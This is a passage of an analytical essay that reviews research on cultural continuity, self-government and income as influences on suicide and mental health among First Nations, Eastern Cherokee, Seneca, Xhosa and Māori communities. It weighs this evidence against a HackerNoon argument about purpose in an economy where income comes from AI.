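Critics therefore have reason to say that Sahlins understates suffering and unequal power. He did concede that contact had destroyed cultures "all too often", but he focused on the survivors' creativity. The anthropologist Roger Keesing, writing about the Pacific, argued that talk of a shared culture could hide the growing gap between rich townspeople and poor villagers. Sahlins replied, in effect, that someone's interest in a tradition does not explain its form. That is a good reply to people who call traditions fake, but it does not answer Keesing's point about who benefits. Goldsmith, in *The Evolution of Marshall Sahlins*, finds a "reactive and melancholy defense of local cultures" in the later work, even though Sahlins mocked other people's gloom.

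The suicide figures are a more serious objection. In the small communities of western and northern Alaska, where people still hunt and share their food, suicide is far more common than among white Alaskans. A culture can evidently survive while its members suffer severe distress. This limits Sahlins's argument but does not refute it, because he claimed that cultures persist, not that their members are well. It also weakens despondency theory, which treats distress as a sign that the culture has gone.

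Some Indigenous researchers think traditional culture can help prevent suicide. Kapelow (2024) reported for the radio station KYUK on a programme in the Yukon-Kuskokwim Delta that bases suicide prevention on Alaska Native traditions instead of relying only on treatment and counselling. The programme reflects a belief among people who know the region that the traditions still have meaning for the young, though its existence does not prove that it works.

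### Humiliation

The anthropologist Joel Robbins accepts that people can use foreign things for their own purposes, but argues that they sometimes stop wanting to. His book *Becoming Sinners* (2004) is about the Urapmin, some 390 people in the mountains of western Papua New Guinea. Before colonial rule they had held a high place in the ritual life of their region. Then the government and a Baptist mission set up elsewhere, and the Urapmin became marginal in a world that other people ran. No Western missionary ever lived among them. They sent their young people away to learn about Christianity, and after a revival in 1977 the whole community converted and dismantled its old religion, removing the ancestors' bones from the cult houses.

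Robbins explains this partly by humiliation. He took the idea from Sahlins, who wrote that people must learn to despise what they are before they will want to become somebody else. In Robbins's account, the Urapmin first felt humiliated in terms of their own values, because they had cared about ritual importance and lost it. That made them ready to adopt a new set of values as a whole, instead of fitting pieces of it into the old one.

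This is the best support so far for part of the HackerNoon argument. Nobody banned Urapmin ritual or shot at its priests, but a loss of standing helped persuade people to abandon practices central to their lives. However, the colonial state had changed who mattered in the region, so the case does not isolate the effect of meeting superior skill. The Urapmin also prayed, confessed and prepared for the Second Coming with great energy rather than becoming apathetic, though Robbins describes people tormented by a sense of sin because ordinary life kept requiring the wilfulness that their new faith condemned.

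In the Arctic, people also learned shame from institutions that had power over them. The Niutaq Cultural Institute, an Inuit organization in Igloolik, told a 2003 conference on suicide prevention that residential schools had taken children as young as five, and that staff had abused them and made them ashamed of who they were. Humiliation and loss of control were not separate causes for those children, because the same schools were responsible for both. The children could not leave, while an Urapmin adult who felt inferior could look for a better religion and bring it home.

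## Self-government, income and mental health in British Columbia and among the Eastern Cherokee

Governments took control of nearly every Arctic community within a few decades, which left few that had escaped control long enough to compare with the rest. British Columbia, on Canada's Pacific coast, allows a better comparison. Its First Nations, Indigenous peoples distinct from the Inuit and the Métis, belong to nearly 200 mostly small communities called bands. All came under the same federal laws, but by the late 1980s some had won back far more control over their land, schools and services than others. If losing control does the harm, the bands that had regained more of it should have had fewer suicides.

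They might also have had fewer suicides because they had more money. The best evidence on the effect of money comes from the Eastern Band of Cherokee Indians in North Carolina, which in 1996 began paying all its members a share of casino profits. Researchers were already studying local children's mental health, so they could compare the same children before and after the payments began.

### Why continuity might protect the young

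In *Cultural Continuity as a Hedge Against Suicide in Canada's First Nations* (1998), the psychologists Chandler and Lalonde asked why so few of the people who think about suicide attempt it. They answered that people normally protect their future self because they see it as the same person they are now. Someone who loses this sense of connection has less reason to care about a future that seems to belong to a stranger.

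Teenagers have to rebuild their sense of being the same person over time more than once. When researchers asked young people why they were still the same person despite having changed, the youngest pointed to fixed details such as their name or fingerprints. Older ones said that their personality or soul had stayed the same, or that their past had made them who they were. Chandler and Lalonde thought that teenagers who had rejected a childish answer but not yet found a better one were briefly at greater risk of suicide. This would explain why suicide attempts peak in adolescence and why most young people who survive one do not become suicidal adults.

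They tested the idea in a psychiatric hospital. They asked patients to explain how Ebenezer Scrooge could still be the same man after changing completely in *A Christmas Carol*, and then to answer the same question about themselves. Of about 50 actively suicidal adolescents, 84 per cent could find no answer. The other patients always found one, though it was often immature. But the suicidal patients were already in crisis when they answered, and despair itself could make it hard to imagine a future.

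Chandler and Lalonde extended the theory to whole communities. A culture gives young people a past to belong to and a future to expect, which can support them while their sense of self is changing. Chandler and Lalonde called this cultural continuity. Canadian governments had outlawed First Nations ceremonies, suppressed their languages and taken their children away to school. Communities that were restoring their culture and regaining control of their future should therefore have fewer youth suicides. Cultural continuity does not depend on anyone in the community being the best at anything, so this explanation of despair differs from HackerNoon's.

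### Six markers in 196 bands

The British Columbia coroner's records for 1987 to 1992 showed 97 suicides among Native people aged 15 to 24, or 108.4 per 100,000 a year, compared with 24.0 for all young people in the province. Chandler and Lalonde sorted 196 bands by six yes-or-no markers, using information that government agencies already collected, and compared their youth suicide rates.

| Marker | What counted | Rate with marker | Rate without |
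|---|---|---|---|
| Self-government | Unusual success in negotiating economic and political independence | 18.2 | 121.0 |
| Land claims | Early action to secure title to traditional land | 86.8 | 147.3 |
| Education | Most students attended a band-run school | 71.1 | 116.2 |
| Health services | Some direct control, such as funding for permanent staff | 89.0 | 125.1 |
| Cultural facilities | At least one building set aside for cultural use | 99.4 | 128.7 |
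| Police and fire services | Substantial local control | 99.0 | 123.7 |

The two education rates do not match the paper's figures for the shares of young people and deaths, which imply rates of about 56 and 123. The mistake does not change the direction of the result. Bands with none of the markers had a combined rate of 137.5, and bands with all six had no youth suicides.

Chandler and Lalonde's follow-up, *Cultural Continuity as a Moderator of Suicide Risk among Canada's First Nations*, covered 1993 to 2000 and also counted adult suicides. They added two markers, whether women held most of the seats on the band council and whether child and family services were under local control, which Aboriginal leaders had asked them to include. In the 1960s, welfare agencies had taken large numbers of Aboriginal children from their parents and placed many of them with non-Aboriginal families, in what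 became known as the Sixties Scoop.

Each marker was again associated with a lower suicide rate, and bands with all eight had no suicides. In each period, more than half the bands had no youth suicides, generally the same ones both times.

Some of the markers are hard to interpret. In the House of Commons Standing Committee on Indigenous and Northern Affairs' *INAN Committee Meeting* (2016), Lalonde said he and Chandler had wondered whether the result for women councillors reflected the women themselves or the kind of community that elects them. A graduate student drove around the province to ask the women how they had become involved in government. Almost all of them talked about preparing the next generation, without being prompted about suicide or young people's health.

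### How much the small numbers can show

Later accounts have exaggerated the results. The 1998 paper refers to communities with youth suicide rates some 800 times the national average. Its highest rate for any band was 3,636.4 per 100,000, about 150 times the rate for all young people in the province. A multiple of 800 would require a national rate of about 4.5 per 100,000. In 2016 Chandler gave Parliament a similar figure for Canadian youth, but it is less than a fifth of the provincial rate in his paper. The 800 cannot be a number of deaths per 100,000 either, since no rate in the paper has that value.

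Accounts of the bands with no markers vary just as much. Their youth suicide rate of 137.5 was nearly six times the provincial rate for youth. Chandler and Lalonde's *Cultural Continuity as a Protective Factor Against Suicide in First Nations Youth* describes it as more than 10 times the national average, which would be right if that average was below 13.75. Wise Practices' *Strengthening Indigenous Identity* quotes a 2006 article by Chandler and a different co-author that puts it at more than 100 times, which the original figures do not support. *The Culture is Prevention Project* says the research covered 2,495 Native youth suicides, but that was the province's total for people of all ages and backgrounds.

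The claim that over 90 per cent of the suicides occurred in fewer than 10 per cent of bands also cannot be right for the first period. According to the 1998 paper, 111 bands had no youth suicides, so the other 85 had at least one each. Fewer than 10 per cent of bands means at most 19. The other 66 bands with suicides had at least 66 of the 97 deaths, so those 19 had at most 31, or about a third. For the second period, Chandler and Lalonde report that roughly 90 per cent of suicides occurred in 12 per cent of bands. That may be correct, but they give no counts to check it against.

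Small populations make very high and very low rates likely. The band with the highest rate could have had two suicides in five years among eleven young people, and a band may have had none because it has few young people. If the 97 deaths had been spread at random over 196 bands of equal size, about 120 bands would have had none. So by itself, the fact that 111 bands had no suicides is not evidence that those communities were doing something that prevented them.

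Chandler and Lalonde knew about this problem and grouped the bands into 29 tribal councils, which are alliances of neighbouring or related bands. Six councils still had no youth suicides, while the highest rate was 633 per 100,000. If the councils had been equal in size and risk, chance alone would have left only about one without a youth suicide. The councils were not equal in size, but the result makes real differences between them more plausible. Largely the same bands also stayed free of suicide over 14 years, which is stronger evidence.

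Comparing combined rates, as in the table, avoids some of the difficulty because it accounts for population. But the most impressive result still depends on few deaths. About 2,200 young people lived in self-governing bands, and the reported rate implies that two of them died by suicide. At the rate in the other bands, about 13 would have died. This difference is too large to dismiss as luck. However, one suicide in a small community can lead to others, so clustered deaths are weaker evidence than the same number of unconnected ones.

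Chandler and Lalonde argued that they did not need significance tests for the individual markers because they had counted every recorded suicide, not a sample. But chance still affects a complete count, since an identical community could easily have had one more or one fewer death. They also applied this reasoning inconsistently. When suicide rates differed between urban, rural and remote bands in the second period, they tested the difference and set it aside because it was not statistically significant.

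### What could explain the pattern

Even if the differences are real, they may not mean that control prevents suicide. A community with less drinking and fewer deaths has more energy to negotiate with governments and is more likely to succeed. Good leaders might both win self-government and help young people in other ways. Chandler and Lalonde accepted that a third factor could explain both self-government and fewer suicides.

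In 2016 Chandler told the House of Commons Standing Committee on Indigenous and Northern Affairs that suicide was most common in communities that had tried to gain self-government but then hit "some kind of glass ceiling", sometimes after going deeply into debt for legal help. This fits poorly with the original theory, which treats efforts to reclaim a culture as protective in themselves. It may mean that control helps only if it is real, and that a failed attempt leaves people worse off. But communities already in trouble may also be more likely to fail in their negotiations.

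The best test would be to follow bands as they gained control and see whether suicide fell afterwards. Chandler and Lalonde lacked the data to do this. Lalonde told the committee about a woman whose community had used their research to justify building a cultural centre. She said the community had a serious suicide problem 15 years earlier but no longer did. The centre also employed 21 people, so any effect of culture can't be separated from the effect of jobs.

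A pattern among communities also may not hold for the people in them. The study did not ask any of the young people in the 196 bands whether they felt connected to their past or future. A self-governing band might have had fewer suicides for another reason, such as having a permanent nurse at its clinic. In Australia, *Protective Factors against Self-Harm and Suicidality among Australian Indigenous Adolescents* examined individual families and found, to the researchers' surprise, no protective effect from how much parents thought their children valued their cultural identity. This result illustrates the problem, although a parent's opinion is a poor guide to what a teenager feels.

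The label "cultural continuity" is also questionable. Oster, Grier and colleagues (2014) point out in *Cultural continuity, traditional Indigenous language, and diabetes in Alberta First Nations* that the markers seem to measure local autonomy as well as culture. *Trends in Adolescent Suicide by Method in the US, 1999-2020* classes five of the six markers as advocacy, protest and empowerment, and only cultural facilities as culture. Owning a fire engine, for example, does not obviously connect a community's teenagers with their ancestors. In the original figures, self-government had by far the strongest association with lower suicide, and cultural facilities had one of the weakest. This favours agency over meaning as the explanation, although the presence of a building is a very crude measure of culture.

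In 2007 Darcy Hallett, Chandler and Lalonde compared British Columbia bands by whether most members could hold a conversation in an Aboriginal language. According to Wise Practices, youth suicide was six times as common in bands where fewer than half could. This result is harder to explain by control alone, because a language can survive in a community with little political power. It could reflect families and elders who stayed together, since parents and grandparents are usually the ones who pass on a language.

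Oster and colleagues found a similar pattern for diabetes in 31 First Nations in Alberta. The share of adults with the disease ranged from 1.2 to 18.3 per cent across the communities. It was lower where more people knew their traditional language, even after they allowed for income, unemployment and schooling. They did not allow for age or weight, and earlier studies had found less diabetes in remote communities, where languages may also survive better.

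The Cree and Blackfoot leaders whom Oster and colleagues interviewed said self-determination would mean little unless it grew out of traditional culture, and one said dependency on government "is a killer". They also thought Alberta's First Nations had very little self-determination, so the researchers did not try to compare communities by it.

### Poverty within and between communities

To check whether poverty explained the differences, Chandler and Lalonde combined measures such as unemployment, crowding, education and dependence on government income into an index of each band's economic status. Suicide was slightly less common in better-off bands, but the correlation was only .11 and not statistically significant. They concluded that economic status was largely unrelated to suicide.

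This conclusion is too strong. Nearly all the bands were poor, as the researchers noted, and Lalonde told the parliamentary committee that they may have differed too little for an economic effect to show. If everybody in a town smokes, smoking cannot explain why one street has more lung cancer than another, but it can explain why the town has more than towns where fewer people smoke. Chandler and Lalonde also reported a correlation for economic status but compared suicide rates between bands with and without each marker, so their results do not show the relative strength of the two influences. In the same chapter they called wholesale economic reform "almost guaranteed to work" against suicide, but thought it politically unlikely.

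National data suggest that income matters a great deal. Kumar and Tjepkema, in *Suicide among First Nations people, Métis and Inuit (2011-2016)*, linked answers to a 2011 Canadian household survey with death records up to 2016. First Nations adults aged 25 and over had about twice the suicide risk of non-Indigenous adults of the same age and sex. Allowing for household income alone reduced the risk by 35 per cent. Income, employment, education, marital status and whether people lived on a reserve together accounted for 78 per cent of the excess risk, and the rest was not statistically significant.

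These results are compatible with Chandler and Lalonde's. They concern why First Nations adults die by suicide more often than other Canadians, while Chandler and Lalonde mostly studied why some First Nations communities lose more young people to suicide than others. Poverty may explain much of the gap between First Nations adults and other Canadians, and the amount of control communities have may explain some of the differences among them. Loss of control may also have caused some of the poverty. Alberta leaders told Oster and colleagues that the Indian Act, the federal law governing First Nations, made it hard to borrow money or start a business. Adjusting for income could therefore hide some of the harm done by the loss of control.

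Kumar and Tjepkema also found that just over 60 per cent of the First Nations bands they could study, and 78 per cent of those in British Columbia, had no suicides in the period. This confirms that suicides are unevenly distributed across bands, but Kumar and Tjepkema did not test the continuity markers. At the time, nobody had published a study that replicated the British Columbia findings in another place.

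More recent figures from British Columbia are mixed. The Government of British Columbia's *First Nations Population Health and Wellness Agenda* (2024) puts the suicide rate among First Nations people aged 15 to 24 at 28 per 100,000 in 2017–2021, about a quarter of the rate Chandler and Lalonde reported for 1987 to 1992. The rate was 31 in 2013–2017, and the province's First Nations Health Authority treats the difference as little or no change. But the rate among all young people also seems to have fallen since the 1980s. The Government of British Columbia's *Creating Connection, Supporting Strengths*, a coroners' panel report covering 2019 to 2023, found that the rate among young Status First Nations people was four times the provincial rate, compared with about 4.5 times in Chandler and Lalonde's first study. The comparison is rough because the agencies define the groups differently, but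 greater local control since that study has evidently not closed the gap.

### Self-rule as a source of income

Self-government can also raise incomes. Stephen Cornell and Joseph Kalt founded the Harvard Project on American Indian Economic Development in 1987 to find out why some US reservations prospered while others stayed very poor. Natural resources and education did not explain enough of the difference. Cornell and Kalt concluded that tribes did best when they made the main decisions themselves and had institutions that could carry them out, such as courts independent of the tribal council. They found no case of lasting economic success in which outsiders were in charge.

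They argue partly from incentives. A federal official who mismanages a reservation's forest keeps his job, whereas tribal leaders and their neighbours lose income. In 1994 Matthew Krepps and Richard Caves tested this on reservation forests, some managed by tribes and others by the federal Bureau of Indian Affairs. Where tribes took over more of the work, workers produced more and the timber sold for better prices. This is stronger evidence than a general comparison of rich and poor reservations, because the industry was the same. But the tribes that took over may already have been better organized.

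Cornell and Kalt also argued that formal self-government was not enough by itself, because institutions have to match a people's own ideas about who should hold power. The White Mountain Apache in Arizona and the Oglala Sioux of Pine Ridge in South Dakota both had constitutions on a federal model, with a strong elected leader. In Cornell and Kalt's account, having a strong leader resembled older Apache practice but clashed with the Oglala tradition of dispersed authority, and the Apache economy did much better. The Apache also had valuable timber and tourism, so the comparison is only suggestive.

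The US government placed some bands that had governed themselves separately on shared reservations. In 2014 the economist Christian Dippel estimated that incomes on those reservations were about 30 per cent lower than on reservations whose people had a history of shared government, and he traced much of the gap to political conflict. This suggests that a legal right to govern helps less when outsiders have decided who must govern together.

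### Casino payments in North Carolina

The Eastern Cherokee descend largely from people who avoided removal in the 1830s, when the US government forced most of the Cherokee nation west. In 1993 a team led by Jane Costello of Duke University began the Great Smoky Mountains Study of 1,420 children aged 9, 11 or 13 in rural western North Carolina. A quarter were American Indian, mostly Eastern Cherokee, and most of the others were white. The researchers regularly interviewed the children and their parents about psychiatric symptoms.

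From 1996 the Eastern Band paid every member a share of the profits from its casino, whatever their income and whether or not they worked. The payments grew from about $500 a year to around $9,000 by 2006. The tribe held children's shares in trust until they grew up. Non-Indian families in the same counties received nothing.

Studies of poverty rarely have such a clear comparison. Poor children have more psychiatric symptoms on average, but poverty need not be the cause, because a parent's mental illness can both reduce the family's income and affect the child. The casino raised Cherokee incomes regardless of how well any particular parent was coping.

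In 2003 Costello and colleagues compared children's psychiatric symptoms in the four years before the casino opened and the four years after. Before it opened, children whose families would later leave poverty had an average of 4.28 symptoms, close to the 4.38 of children who would stay poor and well above the 2.75 of children who were never poor. After the payments began, symptoms among the children who left poverty fell to the level of those who had never been poor. Children who stayed poor did not improve, although their families also received payments.

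The improvement was in symptoms such as aggression, defiance and rule-breaking, and better parental supervision accounted for about three-quarters of it. Anxiety and depression did not change. Demoralization is much closer to depression than to bad behaviour, so these early results provide little evidence about whether money restores a child's hope.

In 2010, Randall Akee and colleagues published a study of schooling and crime. They compared Cherokee and non-Cherokee children of different ages, because the youngest group had lived at home with the extra income the longest. In the poorest households, an extra $4,000 a year led to about one more year of education by age 21. It also reduced the chance of committing a minor crime at 16 or 17 by 22 per cent. Parents did not work noticeably less. Part of the effect on schooling may have come from the rules of the trust, since young people who finished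 high school could collect their money at 18, while others had to wait until 21.

Costello and colleagues followed 1,185 of the participants into adulthood in another 2010 study. At 21, about 30 per cent of the American Indian participants had a psychiatric or substance use disorder, compared with 36 per cent of the others. The difference was mainly in alcohol and cannabis problems. Among the American Indians, those who had been youngest when the payments began did best. Money received in adulthood made no difference to participants' mental health. The earlier payments seem to have helped by changing the homes children grew up in. In 2022 William Copeland and colleagues reported that, by age 30, people whose families had received the payments also had fewer symptoms of anxiety and depression.

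Besides funding the payments, the casino brought jobs and paid for tribal services, which may have produced some of the benefits. But non-Indian families could also work at the casino, and the researchers compared changes among children in the same area. A general improvement in Cherokee life also doesn't easily explain the pattern by age, because it should have helped the older children too.

### Did unearned income demoralize people?

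The HackerNoon article predicts that a monthly cheque will not restore dignity to people who have lost their purpose. A harsher version of the argument is that unearned money destroys purpose by removing the need to work. The Cherokee evidence counts strongly against this harsher version, at least for payments of this size. Parents kept working and supervised their children more closely, and their children stayed in school longer and had fewer problems with alcohol.

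The payments did cause some harm. Tim Bruckner and colleagues found in 2011 that the Eastern Cherokee had more than twice the expected number of accidental deaths in months when the tribe made large payments. They suspected that people travelled more and drank more when the money arrived. The tribe paid in large sums twice a year, so smaller, more frequent payments might have prevented some of these deaths. Akee and colleagues reported in 2013 that adolescents from the poorest households gained weight, while those from better-off households did not.

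These are serious harms, but they do not resemble a general loss of purpose. Another study by Akee and colleagues found that children from the poorer families who received payments were more likely to vote as adults, although their parents' voting did not change. This is evidence against a loss of purpose, because people who thought their choices made no difference would have had little reason to vote.

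The milder claim, that money cannot replace purpose, is harder to test with the Cherokee payments. A few thousand dollars a year supplemented wages without replacing them, and people could still find jobs that needed doing. That might not be true for people living on income from AI profits. The payments also didn't have to make up for anything the Cherokee parents had lost to machines.

### Money from a business the tribe owned

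The British Columbia research seems to link better mental health to self-government, and the Cherokee research seems to link it to income, but the Cherokee income also depended on self-government. The Eastern Band negotiated a gambling agreement with the state, owned the casino and hired a company to run it. Its elected government decided to divide the profits between payments to members and community services. The payments were unearned income for members, but they were also dividends from a business their own government had built.

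Self-government alone cannot explain the results, because the Eastern Band had its own government long before 1996 and the children's behaviour improved only after the money arrived. Non-Indian children whose families left poverty during the same years improved in much the same way, though they had no tribal government or casino payments. Most of those families had presumably found better work, so they may have been coping better to begin with. Even so, their children's improvement suggests that extra money helps children whoever provides it.

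It is unknown whether the same sum from a federal agency would have done as much good, and the conditions attached to it would probably have mattered. The Crow did not have to work for their rations either, but officials used the food to pressure parents. Cherokee parents received their payments regardless of how they raised their children, and they could vote for a different council if they disliked how the tribe used the rest of the profits.

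## Revival among the Seneca and the Māori

The Eastern Cherokee casino payments helped children within a few years, but a people who have lost most of their land and institutions may need generations to recover. Observers expected both the Seneca of western New York and the Māori of New Zealand to disappear. Both recovered even though the settlers around them remained richer and more powerful, which one would not expect from HackerNoon's argument.

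### Handsome Lake's visions

The Seneca are one of the six nations of the Haudenosaunee, or Iroquois, confederacy. Most Seneca sided with Britain in the American Revolution. In 1779 American troops burned dozens of Haudenosaunee towns, along with their corn and orchards. Britain made peace in 1783 without providing for its allies.

The Seneca then lost most of their land. According to *The Most Valuable Lands*, by John and Puglionesi, the financier Robert Morris bought nearly 3.5 million acres in the 1797 Treaty of Big Tree and left the Seneca about 200,000. The Seneca kept a dozen scattered reservations. The historian Oberg writes that Morris's side bribed people and handed out alcohol freely at the negotiations. Men who had won honour as warriors, hunters and diplomats now had far fewer chances to do so, and drinking, quarrels and fear of witchcraft troubled some villages.

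Handsome Lake had been a heavy drinker himself. He was about 64 when he fell ill in the village of his half-brother Cornplanter, a Seneca war chief. In June 1799 he collapsed, and his family thought he had died. When he revived, he said messengers from the Creator had told him what his people were doing wrong. He had more visions over the following months and preached until his death in 1815.

His followers call his teachings the Gaiwiio, or Good Message. He condemned four evils above all: whiskey, witchcraft, magic charms, and medicines that prevented or ended pregnancy. He told husbands not to desert their wives and mothers not to break up their daughters' marriages. He let people adopt the settlers' houses, livestock, and ploughs, but told them to keep their main ceremonies and stop selling land.

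Quaker missionaries living nearby reported that drinking fell sharply within a few years, and President Thomas Jefferson congratulated Handsome Lake on the change in 1802. A century later, people evidently still drank too much, but they also still had a respected way of giving it up. In *The Code of Handsome Lake, the Seneca Prophet*, Parker mentions that 136 Seneca on the Allegany reservation promised to stop drinking in 1909.

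Farming changed less than the Quakers wanted. Seneca women had always grown most of the food. According to *Ours from the top to the very bottom* (Dennis, 2020), more men began ploughing and growing grain, but women still did most of the farming. Men found other work in the forests. In 1803 a Pittsburgh merchant described Seneca men floating sawn boards downriver to sell, and two years later a missionary found smiths, carpenters and barrel-makers at Allegany. The Quakers had arrived in 1798 with tools and training, so Handsome Lake was not solely responsible for these changes.

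Handsome Lake strengthened the bond between husband and wife, which weakened the authority of older women, who had traditionally led households of related families. He also accused opponents of witchcraft, and Seneca people killed some of those accused, many of them women. In *Seneca Possessed*, Dennis connects the witch-hunts with the wider crisis the Seneca were living through. He also describes how, when New York tried a chief named Tommy Jemmy in 1821 for executing a supposed witch, the Seneca successfully defended their right to govern themselves.

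### Wallace's stages

The anthropologist Anthony Wallace used Handsome Lake's movement as his main example of a revitalization movement. In *Revitalization Movements*, Wallace (1956) defined such a movement as a deliberate, organized effort by members of a society "to construct a more satisfying culture". He thought religious revivals, utopian communities and revolutions all followed much the same course.

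Wallace's theory rests on what he called the mazeway, which Urban's memoir *Anthony F. C. Wallace* (2016) describes as a person's mental map of goals and dangers, of the self and other people, and of ways to get things done. In 1750, a Seneca man's mazeway showed him how to become respected, but by 1795 many of the ways it contained no longer worked. Wallace thought that people under this kind of stress could suddenly reorganize the whole map, often in a vision, and that a prophet could then teach the new map to others.

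| Stage | What happens | Seneca example |
|---|---|---|
| Steady state | Accepted ways of living satisfy most people | The confederacy's heyday around 1700 |
| Individual stress | More and more people find that the accepted ways fail them | War, defeat and loss of land |
| Cultural distortion | Harmful responses such as heavy drinking become customary | Drinking and fear of witches in the 1790s |
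| Revitalization | A leader forms a code, wins followers and changes how people live | Handsome Lake's preaching from 1799 |
| New steady state | The changed way of life becomes normal | The Longhouse religion |

Much of the work comes in the fourth stage, when the leader has to communicate the code, organize disciples and adapt the message to overcome resistance. If enough people change how they live, the movement then becomes an established institution, usually a church or a political party.

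Parker describes how the Seneca managed this last step. Decades after Handsome Lake's death, his preachers met at Cold Spring, where he had once lived, and found that their versions of the teachings differed. They chose a chief named John Jacket to settle the wording, which he wrote out in Seneca, and the others memorized the parts they had wrong. By Parker's time six authorized speakers travelled between reservations, and each recitation took three days. Several thousand people still followed the religion in the late twentieth century.

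In his encyclopedia article *Nativism And Revivalism*, Wallace favoured the view that such movements begin when people see a wide gap between their own lives and a good life they remember or see others living. He argued that poverty alone does not explain the movements, since extreme deprivation can make people apathetic. Nor does contact with a more powerful society, since many peoples respond to it with ordinary politics. He stressed that a good life generally includes self-respect and the respect of others. The Christian converts whom Rivers saw thriving in Melanesia may have found some of this respect in their new religion.

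### How far had the Seneca collapsed?

In *The Death and Rebirth of the Seneca* (1970), Wallace called the last chapter before Handsome Lake's visions "Slums in the Wilderness". Urban points out that the book is a story of redemption in a broadly Christian and Western pattern, which may have helped its popularity. Such a story needs a low point, and some of Wallace's sources needed one too, because the Gaiwiio opens with scenes of drunkenness and the Quakers had come to improve the people they described.

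By contrast, Dennis describes the Seneca as a resourceful people who reorganized after the war and combined farming, forestry and trade. Reformers kept urging them to become farmers, although they already were. The loss of game was unwelcome but did not cripple their economy, which depended only partly on hunting. Land speculators had an interest in calling the Seneca backward, since this helped them argue that someone else should have the land.

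However, much of his economic evidence dates from after 1799. A sawmill in 1803 is compatible with despair in 1798 followed by the sort of recovery Wallace described. The continuity in women's farming is a better objection, because a society that still fed itself had not lost all its working institutions.

Buffalo Creek, a large reservation near Lake Erie, raises another doubt. Its best-known leader was the orator Red Jacket, a rival whom Handsome Lake accused of witchcraft. The Tuscarora historian Alyssa Mt. Pleasant treats Buffalo Creek between 1780 and 1825 as a place of recovery and resistance, where people debated their circumstances and worked out ways to persist, according to Shekon Neechie's page about her. If she is right, Handsome Lake's religion was only one of the Seneca's routes to recovery. Drinking and fear at Cornplanter's village were probably as bad as Wallace thought, but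 he had less reason to describe all the Seneca that way.

Anthropologists have also criticized the theory itself. In *Reassessing Revitalization Movements*, Barker reviews a 2004 book of the same name in which Jukka Siikala and Paul Roscoe find the model too static. Siikala argues that Polynesian movements made societies more divided instead of restoring a balance. Roscoe describes eighty years of religious experiment in one part of New Guinea, far too long to be a reaction to a single crisis. Other contributors describe people who took up a new religion because they liked it. Barker asks what is left of the theory if stress is no longer the cause. Wallace's observation that people can change their culture on purpose still stands, and the despondency theory Sahlins mocked leaves it out.

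### The Xhosa cattle-killing

Revitalization movements often fail. Wallace attributes these failures to suppression by force, disappointed prophecies and too few followers. The Ghost Dance on the Plains declined after American troops massacred Sioux people at Wounded Knee in 1890 and the promised new world did not arrive. The Xhosa of what is now South Africa's Eastern Cape suffered a much larger disaster after most of them followed a prophecy.

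The Xhosa had resisted colonial expansion for nearly eighty years and had just lost another war when lungsickness, a cattle disease, arrived on a European ship in 1853. One chief, Phatho, lost 2,400 of his 2,500 cattle. In April 1856 a girl named Nongqawuse said she had met men who had died long before, and that they had told her people must give up witchcraft, kill all their cattle and stop planting. The dead would then rise, and healthy new cattle and plentiful food would appear. Her uncle Mhlakaza spread the message, and the Xhosa king, Sarhili, supported it.

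*The Central Beliefs of the Xhosa Cattle-Killing* (Peires, 1987) reports that about 85 per cent of Xhosa men killed their cattle and destroyed their corn over the next thirteen months. They slaughtered an estimated 400,000 animals. About 40,000 people starved to death, and at least as many left home to look for food. By the end of 1857, more than 29,000 Xhosa had registered to work in the Cape Colony. The colony's government gave most of the remaining Xhosa land to white settlers and its African allies.

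Peires argues that the prophecy made sense to people at the time. The Xhosa had fenced off their herds and burned the surrounding pasture, but the disease had spread anyway. They believed that wrongdoing could make cattle sick, so it was reasonable to think that infected herds had to be killed before clean ones could come. Missionaries had also taught them that the dead would rise, and a chief named Mhala asked why cattle should not rise too.

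Peires also identifies Mhlakaza as Wilhelm Goliath, a Christian convert who had worked for an Anglican archdeacon. Davies's *Raising the dead* (2007) calls this identification a "delusion" in its title. If Peires is wrong, he loses one link between the missions and the prophecy, but he has others, including Nxele, a prophet who had mixed Christian and Xhosa ideas forty years earlier.

The Xhosa did not think the British surpassed them at everything. Mhala's son granted that the English had great skill in "arts and manufactures", but asked, "may not we surpass you in our knowledge of other things?" Peires calls Xhosa society demoralized by defeat and land loss, but most households still made great sacrifices in an enormous common effort because they expected a better world.

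No one in 1856 could have used Wallace's stages to predict that the Xhosa movement would end so badly. Like the Seneca, the Xhosa had suffered years of stress before a prophet offered a code and found eager followers. But a Xhosa family that killed its cattle faced ruin unless Nongqawuse was right, whereas a Seneca family that stopped drinking was better off even if Handsome Lake's visions were false. Nongqawuse's promise was also specific and immediate, unlike radical hope, which leaves open what the better future will contain. Handsome Lake did predict that the world would end in fire, but the code that Parker published puts this in the year 2100, so his followers never had to risk their harvests on the prediction.

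The Xhosa survived as a people. Millions of South Africans now speak their language, which is one of the country's official languages.

### The Māori population recovers

The Māori population fell from up to 100,000 in 1769, when James Cook first arrived in New Zealand, to 42,113 in 1896, according to maorilanguage.info's *FAQ about Māori Population*. Introduced diseases caused much of the decline, and wars between tribes newly armed with muskets killed many thousands. Māori chiefs signed the Treaty of Waitangi with Britain in 1840, and the Māori text promised them continued authority over their lands and treasures. But by the early 1890s, purchase and confiscation had left Māori with less than a fifth of the country.

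Many colonists thought that Māori would die out. In the 1850s Isaac Featherston, a doctor and politician, said that the colonists' duty was to smooth the pillow of a dying race. Others attributed the decline to a law of nature, which excused the colonists from blame.

The Māori population was already growing again by the 1901 census. The best-known health reforms had barely begun, so rising immunity to the introduced diseases probably started the recovery. Reformers then supported it. Former pupils of Te Aute, a Māori boarding school, formed a group that became known as the Young Māori Party. A 1900 law set up elected Māori councils that could make local rules about water, housing and alcohol. Māui Pōmare, the first Māori to qualify as a doctor, became the government's Māori health officer in 1901, and another doctor, Peter Buck (Te Rangi Hīroa), joined him in 1905. They travelled from village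 to village, and people were more likely to listen to them than to a stranger.

The government gave the councils little money, and the 1918 influenza epidemic killed Māori at several times the rate of other New Zealanders. The Māori population still grew, especially as treatment for tuberculosis improved after the Second World War. The reformers' contribution is therefore hard to measure, but they showed that Māori could run a public health campaign among their own people.

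They were also ready to give up some traditions. In 1907 Māori members of parliament supported a law against traditional healers, whom they blamed for avoidable deaths. Apirana Ngata, the group's leading politician, promoted modern farming on Māori land and founded a school of traditional carving. He later advised a schoolgirl to use the tools of the Pākehā (New Zealanders of European descent) for her material needs and to keep her ancestors' treasures for her spirit. Plenty Coups had given young Crow similar advice about the whites' knowledge.

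In the 2023 census, 887,493 people identified as Māori, or 17.8 per cent of the population, according to Stats NZ's *2023 Census national data*. More people, 978,246, had Māori ancestors, because some people know they have Māori ancestry but do not identify as Māori (RNZ, 2024).

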